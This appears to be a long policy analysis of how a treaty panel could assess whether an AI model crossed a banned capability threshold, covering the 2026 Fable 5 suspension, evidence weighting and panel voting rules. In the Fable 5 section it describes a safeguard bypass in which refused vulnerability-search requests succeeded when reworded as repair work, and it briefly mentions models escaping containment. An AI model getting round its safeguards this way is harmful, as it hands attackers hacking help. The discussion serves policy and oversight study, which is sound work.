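The age of the models doesn't explain the conflict. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, two months before the trial began, so the quiz and the trial measured models of about the same generation. Age does matter to a panel judging a model from late 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. State A would call the 2025 trial obsolete, while State B would call it the only direct evidence available.

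The panel could give the mid-2025 models and the disputed one the same quiz. If the disputed model scored 80%, the panel would know that it answers much better than o3, but not how much more it helps people, because one trial can't show how laboratory results rise with quiz scores. The panel would need at least a second trial, perhaps limited to one or two of the hardest tasks so that it took weeks instead of months.

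The wording of the ban also affects how to weigh the evidence. The 2024 red line on weapons of mass destruction depends on how much a system helps other people. If those people are beginners, the trial of novices bears directly on the rule. If they are trained scientists working for a government, the trial is nearly irrelevant, because a scientist who already has the manual skills may lack only the knowledge the quiz measures.

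### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over this kind of evidence. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which used the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, with heavy safeguards added. Security officials were already uneasy about the Mythos models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the 111 that officials had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the government knew of the release in advance and did not object.

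Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes their tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models software containing known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to search it for security problems but helped when the request was worded as ordinary repair work.

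On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

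The government called Anthropic on 12 June. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down and received no details of the threat. Hours of talks failed. Just after 5 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

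Anthropic argued that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported on 30 June that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also reported that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one flaw, something the first statement had not mentioned. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

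This is good evidence if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic ran it and had a lot of money at stake. Moussouris also thought the behaviour was normal defensive work, and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report. She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is useful evidence of how much defenders rely on such models, but weak evidence about the Amazon finding, because by Moussouris's account the signatories hadn't seen the paper.

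The government had a more serious case than its critics allowed. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too good at hacking for general release, so only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had an obvious financial reason to keep quiet. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports White House adviser David Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials told Politico that they had spent hours begging the company to work with them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause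 access.

The officials feared more than the bypass. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Nobody has published evidence of that access, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it. But if officials believed it, a quick, reversible suspension was a defensible choice, because they did not have weeks to check.

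The evidence behind the order is still unpublished. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, was responsible for the assessments, and that the order had not needed a review by other departments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would weaken the case for the order, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published its results, so the only source for them is Anthropic, which benefits from the claim.

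Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, a number given in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen, whereas Anthropic maintained that there had been little risk to begin with, and the two sides settled without resolving this disagreement.

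### Whether the charge concerned ability or safeguards

Nobody in this dispute denied that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If the rule had banned that ability, both models would have violated it at release, regardless of Amazon's bypass.

The bypass was evidence about safeguards, and Anthropic's comparison was a sensible reply to it. If weaker models can do whatever the bypass released, the bypass didn't release the ability that made Mythos special. The comparison is much weaker evidence about what the next bypass might release. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but CNAS points out that the company's own system card reported an AISI bypass that took hours to develop for single exchanges and days to extend to longer tasks. A panel judging Fable 5's safeguards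 would have needed to examine the AISI bypass as closely as Amazon's.

The order mixed the two charges. It covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted partners and whose abilities did not depend on Amazon's trick. Fear that foreign intelligence services would obtain Mythos 5 is a reason to restrict it, but better filters on Fable 5 do little to address that fear. The government still lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic improved the filters and promised closer cooperation, though it may have had other reasons, such as new assurances about who would get access.

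A treaty panel should make the complaining state choose between charging that a model has a banned ability and charging that its safeguards are inadequate, or at least argue each charge separately. For example, State A might submit a prompt that gets past the filters on State B's model. If the treaty bans the ability, the panel should ignore how the filters were bypassed and look at what the model did afterwards. If the treaty requires adequate safeguards, the panel should ask how much of the ability the prompt unlocked and how easily other people could use the same prompt.

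### Absolute and relative thresholds

The strength of Anthropic's argument about weaker models also depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. An absolute threshold forbids any model that can do a certain thing, even if other models can do it too. Proof that eight other models can write the same exploit therefore doesn't clear Fable 5, and is a reason to examine the other eight. A relative threshold forbids a model that adds too much to what people can already get, so the same proof may clear Fable 5.

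Both sides seem to have had relative thresholds in mind. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were comparing the model's full capabilities with those of its rivals, while Anthropic compared only the capabilities the bypass had released. Each side could therefore have accepted the other's facts without changing its conclusion. Riegler and colleagues observe that the disagreement was about what the bypass had added, which component had added it, and over what baseline.

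After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of its 0-to-4 scale for rating jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools score 0. For the others, the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort a working attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have scored highly, but the same behaviour scores 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

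That is sensible for a company deciding which bypass to fix first, but a moving baseline has awkward results for a ban. Suppose a treaty bans any model that succeeds on a set of simulated attacks at least 30 percentage points more often than the best permitted model. The best permitted model succeeds 20% of the time, so State B's model, which succeeds 60% of the time, is banned. A developer in State C then releases a permitted model that succeeds 45% of the time. The limit rises from 50% to 75%, and State B's model becomes lawful even though the model hasn't changed. State B could even encourage State C to release its model.

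An absolute threshold avoids this but may ban a model that adds no danger, such as when anyone can already download an equally capable one. The drafters could instead name the reference models in an annex that can be changed only by vote. State B's model would then stay banned until the members decided otherwise. The drafters would also need to say whether evaluators test the reference models with their safeguards on, because almost any new model looks alarming next to one that refuses half the tasks.

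CNAS recommends that the US government set up a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks, testing them on other companies' models and grading their severity. An international panel could do the same for claims about ability. The central claim in June concerned a handful of software flaws and eight other models, so an independent laboratory with access to Amazon's report could probably have checked it in a few days.

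### When a developer "cannot rule out" a crossing

Developers sometimes add safeguards because they are unsure whether a model has crossed one of their own thresholds. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, OpenAI treated that model as having reached its "High" level in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, though it had no definitive evidence. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

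On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, applied a label without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. The companies define their levels differently, so a panel can't treat the labels as comparable measurements.

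A precautionary classification is a decision about what to do while the facts are uncertain, so it is weak evidence about the facts. Suppose a careful developer says "we cannot rule it out" about 95% of models that have crossed a threshold, and about half of those that are close but have not crossed. If a panel initially thinks a crossing is as likely as not, the statement should raise its belief only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. If the developer instead says that it *has* ruled a crossing out, the panel's belief should fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. The second figure assumes that the developer is just as careful and honest when its product is at stake.

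Under a ban, that assumption becomes doubtful. Today a developer that applies a precautionary label has to add some filters and monitoring, and the label may even advertise how powerful the product is. If a treaty counted "cannot rule out" as an admission, the developer could lose its product, and developers would soon stop using the phrase. It would be better to treat the statement as grounds for an inquiry and for requiring the developer to hand over its test results. The panel should then weigh those results and give the statement little or no further weight, since it is mostly a summary of the same tests.

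### Combining the evidence

Counting the same evidence twice is the easiest mistake to make when several reports agree. Suppose that a model with a banned ability would still fail a certain test 40% of the time, because the evaluators' scaffold doesn't suit it or their prompts are poor. A model without the ability always fails. The panel starts out thinking the model is as likely as not to have the ability, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each independent failure multiplies the odds by 0.4:

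1. After one failure the odds are 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.
2. After two they are 0.16 to 1, or about 14%.
3. After three they are 0.064 to 1, or about 6%.

Now suppose that the three laboratories used the same scaffold, and that an able model fails only when that scaffold is flawed. An able model that fails at one laboratory will therefore fail at the other two. The second and third reports add no evidence, so the panel's belief that the model is able should stay at about 29%. A government that counted the three failures as separate evidence of safety would underestimate that probability by a factor of nearly five.

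Real cases will lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a scaffold is so unsuitable that an able model always fails with it, and that an able model otherwise fails one time in seven. The overall failure rate is still 40%. Three failures with one scaffold would reduce the panel's belief that the model has the ability to about 23%, and a hundred more with the same scaffold would hardly change it. One further failure with a different, unrelated scaffold would reduce it to about 11%. A panel with a limited budget should therefore try a new method before running more repetitions. It can estimate the 40% by trying each scaffold on models that it already knows have the ability.

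A success can outweigh several failures if it is genuine. Suppose a model with the ability succeeds 60% of the time, and one without it appears to succeed 5% of the time because of leaked solutions or scoring errors. Starting from even odds, one success and two independent failures give a probability of about 68% that the model has the ability. If the panel checks the successful run and reduces the chance of a false success to 1%, the probability rises to about 91%, so reading one transcript closely may be more useful than commissioning another test.

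The same caution applies to testimony on both sides of the Fable 5 dispute. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials, and CNAS writes that several of them had apparently bypassed the safeguards too. Their reports were strong evidence that the safeguards were weak if each company had found its own bypass, but the six warnings should count as one if the other companies had only heard about Amazon's paper. On the other side, the 80 signatures added very little to Moussouris's reading of the same paper. Similarly, a model that does well on ten sets of virology questions has shown the same kind of knowledge ten times, whereas the laboratory trial adds separate evidence because it tested something else.

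The starting odds remain a matter of judgment. A member who begins 80% sure that State B's model has the ability would be about 20% sure after three independent tests failed to show it, and a member who begins at 20% would end below 2%. They could still agree that the tests had cut each member's odds to about a sixteenth of their starting value.

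## Reporting a finding when the experts disagree

A panel member who ends up 20% sure that State B's model has the banned ability and one who ends up less than 2% sure still have to produce a single report. They could write it in at least five forms:

| Form | How it might read in the invented dispute |
|---|---|
| Consensus text | The model may be able to complete the attack under some conditions. |
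| Majority with named dissent | By two votes to one, the panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold. Dr C dissents because she doubts that the laboratory tested the right weights. |
| Range of probabilities | The members put the probability of a crossing between 25% and 70%. |
| Separate answers | The laboratory tested the right weights (2–1). Fine-tuning revealed an ability the model already had (2–1). The score passed the decision limit (2–1). |
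| Not determined | The panel cannot determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. |

### Consensus text

If the panel agrees on a text, governments can act on it without choosing between experts, and the losing state has no dissenting panel member to quote. The experts on the Al Samoud 2 missile gained both advantages by being unanimous, but they had a calculation to agree on. Members who disagree can usually agree only on vaguer wording, and the sentence in the table would let State A and State B each claim to have won. A member who wants to protect State B can get such vague wording by refusing to sign anything clearer.

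Experts seeking agreement can also leave a disputed risk out of their main figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. For its 2007 report, its scientists could not agree how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might slide into the sea. They projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s and noted that this excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) objected that such numbers focus policymakers on the expected outcome, when they also need to know about the extremes. The IPCC's next assessment, in 2013, included some rapid ice flow and projected 26 to 82 cm, though other changes in method also contributed to the difference.

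The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI included a disclaimer in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that describes the text as a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers can't tell which points members disagree on. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* observed that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, and accused it of smoothing over the disagreements. The panel could still identify them in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027.

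Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a yearly survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to advise on the latest edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says the independent experts had full discretion over its content. Governments could therefore comment on a sentence but, unlike at the IPCC, could not veto it. The first edition, in January 2025, said expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varied greatly, but didn't attribute the views to particular contributors. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, when he told an interviewer for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement.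 That is a good habit for the head of any panel, because it keeps personal opinions from being mistaken for agreed ones.

Vague wording does limited harm in both reports because they survey a whole field. But a panel ruling on a ban has to answer one question about one model, and a finding that the model "may be able" to do something doesn't answer it.

### Majority with named dissent

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the text, finding no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, whose laboratories knew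 most about centrifuges, agreed that the programme had restarted but thought the tubes were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence rejected the view that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. A careful reader of the estimate could have seen that the specialists on tubes and on drones were both in the minority on their own subjects, which a bare vote count would have hidden. But dissenters aren't always right. The State Department's bureau joined the others in wrongly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

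The estimate was secret, but the government released a public version the same month. That version described the dispute over the tubes only as what "most" specialists and "some" others believed, without naming the agencies, and it left out the Air Force's dissent. Members of Congress could read the secret version, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond its five-page summary. A treaty should therefore require every published summary to include the vote and the reasons for any dissent.

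Dissent can also be dishonest, since State B could nominate an expert who would dissent whatever the evidence. The other members can't prevent that, but they can answer her reasons in the same document, and the treaty could require her to say which test result would change her mind.

### A range of probabilities

If the treaty sets a standard in advance, such as restricting a model that is at least 30% likely to have crossed the threshold, the states can compare the panel's single estimate with it. If the panel reported a range from 25% to 70%, the states would be left to argue over which end to use.

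The IPCC has the most experience with reporting findings when experts disagree. It rates its confidence in a conclusion, from very low to very high, by the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. It also defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" as at most 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report and found that they understood these words as much less extreme than the IPCC meant. In a follow-up with 25 samples in 24 countries, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) again found that readers' estimates were too close to 50%. The estimates were closer to the IPCC's meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

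A panel should therefore give numbers. The IPCC defines "unlikely" broadly enough that State B could take it to mean the model had been cleared, while State A took it to mean a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe. Readers could easily confuse a 40% probability that the model has crossed the threshold with a 40% success rate on Simulation 1, so the panel should report both and label them.

A single member can also distort the range. Suppose two members put the probability at 30% and 35%, and a third, loyal to State A, puts it at 95%. The range becomes 30% to 95% and the average 53%, so one person has moved the average above 50%. The median is 35%, and it would still be 35% if the third member had claimed certainty. Reporting the median with the individual figures is safer.

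### Separate answers, and how the voting rule can decide the case

Separate answers let the states see what nobody disputes and confine their argument to the rest. If the panel votes on each point, though, the votes may add up to a conclusion that no member holds. Suppose that a crossing requires all three points in the table below, and each expert doubts a different one:

| | Right weights tested? | Fine-tuning revealed the ability? | Score passed the limit? | Crossing shown? |
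|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Expert 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 |

If the panel votes on each point and deduces the conclusion from the results, it must report a crossing, even though all three experts think that none has been shown. If it votes only on the conclusion, it reports unanimously that no crossing was shown. The experts' opinions are the same in both cases, so whether State B may keep its model depends only on the voting rule.

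Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces this puzzle to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who called it the doctrinal paradox, and to the philosopher Philip Pettit. Christian List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, then showed that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, give every member equal weight, and settle each question from the members' answers to that question alone, in the same way for every question. They prove that when the questions are linked as they are here, no such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences, but they explain that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

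Every way out has to give up one of these requirements:

| Way out | What the panel gives up | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the points and deduce the conclusion | treating every question alike | crossing |
| Vote on the conclusion only | treating every question alike | no crossing shown |
| Let the specialist on each point decide it | equal weight for members | depends on who the specialists are |
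| Require more than three quarters of the votes for any answer | an answer to every question | no crossing shown, all three points left open |
| Rely on members' opinions falling into a pattern | accepting any set of opinions | not available |

The three-quarters rule keeps the panel from accepting all three points while denying a crossing, provided no member contradicts himself. If more than three quarters of the members supported each of these four statements, fewer than a quarter would disagree with each, so at least one member would accept all four, which is a contradiction. Many points would stay open, because a panel of three would have to be unanimous and a panel of twelve would need ten votes.

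List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified the pattern in the last row. Majority votes are consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. A panel whose members differed only in how strictly they judged evidence might line up like this, and the majority would then always agree with the member in the middle. The experts in the table can't be lined up this way, because each is alone in rejecting one point and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

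Splitting or merging questions can change the panel's finding, just as changing the voting rule can. Suppose the chair asks a single question, "Did the laboratory test the right weights and get a score above the limit?" Experts 1 and 3 both answer no, so even a panel that votes point by point now finds no crossing. A chair who knew the members' opinions could write the questions to get either result, so the treaty should fix the list of questions and the voting rule before any case arises.

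Voting only on the conclusion avoids reporting something nobody believes, but it misses more real crossings than voting point by point. Suppose each expert is right about each point 80% of the time, independently of the others. If all three points are true, voting point by point detects the crossing about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% for voting on the conclusion. If one point is false, voting point by point wrongly reports a crossing about 8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for voting on the conclusion. Members who worry most about a missed crossing have a reason to prefer voting point by point.

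On the same assumptions, the split in the table is almost no evidence either way. If each point started at even odds, a 2–1 vote makes it 80% likely, so the chance that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 51%. The panel should report the votes on the points and on the conclusion, then try to resolve the doubts. Expert 1 needs the hash of the weights, Expert 2 needs to see a permitted model after the same training, and Expert 3 needs more attempts.

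### "Not determined"

A finding of "not determined" can be honest, as it was for Iraq's Al Fatah missile, and states can use it to order more tests if the panel lists the missing evidence. Without that list, the finding can hide the panel's fear of offending one side, and it rewards a state that withholds evidence. The panel should therefore name the missing evidence, who holds it, and which results would lead to which finding.

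The treaty must also set the model's status while the question is undecided. The hybrid rule does this by assigning the burden of proof, so "not determined" counts against State B if its model reached the test threshold and against State A if it did not. Members who know this may choose "not determined" for its effect, which is another reason to make them state what information they lack.

### The EU panel's voting rules

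The EU's scientific panel on AI is the closest existing body to the one in the invented dispute, although it only advises. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), if all 60 seats are filled, a qualified alert needs a majority of 31 votes, but a third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request for information from a developer. The lower number is sensible because a question harms a developer less than an accusation does, and a minority with a doubt should be able to look into it.

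The regulation has no rule on minority opinions. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, apart from confidential material and anything that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union", but the panel does not have to record that 29 members disagreed. The panel's rules of procedure could add this requirement. The panel adopts those rules by majority, but its secretariat must first propose them and agree to them. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, helps to run the secretariat, so it has a say in the panel's voting rules.

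The rules of procedure may also allow a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. This is convenient for 60 busy people, but it would be risky for an alert because members who never read the draft could make up the majority.

A larger problem is that when the Commission obtains information from a developer at the panel's request, only the rapporteur, who leads the task, and up to two contributors may see it. The other 57 members could therefore vote on an alert without having read the main evidence for it. The restriction protects trade secrets, but a vote of 40 to 20 would then mostly reflect how far the members trusted three colleagues. A treaty panel should be small enough for every voting member to see all the evidence.

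The EU panel has not yet had a public test of these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that since October the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries into models that escaped containment at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it first met in person on 23 November. It mentions no vote or alert. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* had asked for the minutes of the panel's hearings to be published within two weeks. The final regulation requires only the participation and conclusions to be public, so a disagreement at a hearing could go unrecorded.

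### Whether to publish a split

People who favour a single agreed text fear that each state will cite whichever expert it likes. If the panel finds by two votes to one that a model has crossed the threshold, State B's ministers will quote only the dissenter. Russia's deputy foreign minister called even the unanimous missile report inconclusive, and a published dissent would have given him stronger support.

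This is a real drawback, but a state that wants a friendly expert can hire one without the panel's help. In the panel's report, the dissenter's reasons at least appear beside replies from colleagues who saw the same evidence. A hidden split is also likely to leak, and a government that had already acted on an apparently unanimous finding would then look deceived. In the case of the Iraq estimate, the agencies seem to have done more good by recording their dissents than the government did by blurring them in public, even though the dissents didn't change the policy.

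The stronger argument for discretion is the experts' own safety. A scientist from State B who votes against State B's leading company may lose her job or worse. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels rule on trade disputes between states, protects panellists by keeping their individual opinions anonymous. An AI panel could do the same and publish each dissenter's field instead of the name, so that readers could still tell whether the specialist on fine-tuning disagreed about fine-tuning. Everyone would guess who had dissented on a panel of three, so a panel of seven or nine would protect dissenters better.

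Whatever the panel publishes, the treaty should attach consequences to one answer, reached by a rule fixed beforehand. The dissents can then influence how firmly the states respond without changing which answer counts.

Some states will refuse to be bound even by that answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers requiring a council of experts to approve any relaxation of limits on AI training. A state might weigh the risks differently from the council, for example by worrying more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control. The states together might also be more or less cautious than the council. Governments would see both possibilities as a limit on their sovereignty, and Finke expects this to make them less likely to join. He also thinks governments change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and so want an easy way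 out of any agreement.

One remedy he discusses is to give the council narrower questions. It could ask whether a named version of a model completes Simulation 1 at least half the time, rather than whether AI has become safe enough. A state can accept the answer to the narrower question while keeping its own opinion about the danger. But this doesn't help with a state that objects to international rules as such. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes such rules, arguing that they would hold back innovation, while the EU backs a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for a body to monitor AI safety.

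At the WTO, a panel's ruling takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. The United States came to believe that the appeal judges were exceeding their powers and blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case. A losing state can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. An AI treaty could guard against this by letting its experts stay on until the members agree on successors.

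## Reopening a finding when better methods appear

A finding that both states accept can still go out of date. Suppose the panel finds in May that State B's model completes Simulation 1 in 20% of attempts, below the treaty's 50% threshold. By December a university team has written a better scaffold, and the same weights succeed in 60% of attempts. The panel made no mistake in May, but a government that still relied on its finding in December would underestimate the danger.

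A finding that a model is above the threshold usually lasts longer than a finding that it is below. If the weights have succeeded reliably with a permitted scaffold, they will still succeed with it next year, and new scaffolds can only add ways to succeed. A finding that a model is below an ability-based threshold covers every permitted method, including those nobody has invented yet, so one new method can overturn it.

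A finding that a model has crossed the threshold can become obsolete. A model that could break into networks in 2026 may fail in 2028 because defenders have fixed the flaws it exploits. The panel may also learn that its finding was wrong from the start, for example because the model had memorised the solution to the test.

### How much a fixed model can gain

In 2026, changing the scaffold nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Such a large gain may be unusual, since METR found no clear gain when it compared scaffolds.

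A finding can also become outdated through many modest improvements in method. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of an evaluation whose method has nine parts, such as the reasoning setting, the tools and the scaffold. If each part achieves 95% of the possible performance and the shortfalls multiply, the evaluation captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures about 39%. They caution that the parts interact and can compensate for one another, so the true shortfall may be smaller. They also found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they checked stated when the evaluation took place, so readers often can't tell how old a negative result is.

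Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and ways of generating data. Each kind helped with different tasks, so the researchers compared them by calculating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

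The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, for example, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a model trained with 8 × 10²³ operations would be within the limit. On the tasks that benefit, an improvement equivalent to five times the training compute would make that model perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Davidson and colleagues warn that such improvements may be hard to govern because many different people could make them.

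These figures need some caution because they don't come from original experiments, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so the techniques would probably add less to a model from 2026.

### Setting an expiry date

Some AI companies have responded by promising to test again at intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are also expected to update their reports on their most capable models at least every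 six months, with some exceptions.

A fixed interval is easy to apply, but it treats a model that scored 2% like one that scored 45%. A panel could calculate the expiry date from the score instead. The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A success rate of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a rate of 50% gives odds of 1. Suppose that better methods double a fixed model's odds every six months. Then

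months until the threshold = 6 × log₂(threshold odds / current odds).

For State B's model this is 6 × log₂(1/0.25), or 12 months. Its success rate would be 33% after six months and 50% after a year. But the 20% is only an estimate, and a cautious panel would start from the upper end of its 95% confidence interval:

| Evidence for the 20% | Upper end of the interval | Expiry if the odds double every six months | Expiry if they double every three months |
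|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 10 | 56% | no finding possible | no finding possible |
| 10 successes in 50 | 34% | 5.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 20 successes in 100 | 29% | 7.7 months | 3.8 months |

Fifty more attempts at $120 each would cost State B's developer $6,000. If the score stayed at 20%, the extra attempts would keep the finding valid for one or two months longer, which is well worth the money for a commercial product.

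The rate of improvement used here is invented, and there appears to be no published estimate for network attacks. The panel could estimate the rate by keeping several older models and testing them every three months with the best scaffold available. If an old model's success rate rose from 20% to 33% in six months, its odds of success would have doubled. The estimate might be too low for newer models, because engineers usually design scaffolds for the latest ones.

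When a finding expires, the panel no longer vouches for it, but that doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold. State B should be able to apply for a new test a month before the expiry date, and the old finding should then stay in force until the panel reports. Otherwise, a delay by the panel could force a lawful model off the market.

### When courts and sports tribunals reopen cases

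An expiry date is little help if a much better scaffold appears a week after the panel reports. The panel then needs a rule for reopening a finding early, and courts have long had rules of this kind for their judgments. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can revise a judgment under Article 61 of its Statute. The applicant has to meet five conditions, which the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003) lists:

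1. The applicant has discovered a fact.
2. The fact is decisive.
3. Neither the Court nor the applicant knew it at the time of the judgment.
4. The applicant's ignorance was not due to negligence.
5. The application comes within six months of the discovery and ten years of the judgment.

The Court first checks these conditions and reconsiders the judgment only if the application meets all of them. Few states have applied for revision. Geiß (2003) noted that until shortly before he wrote, the Court had ruled on revision only once, when it unanimously rejected Tunisia's application.

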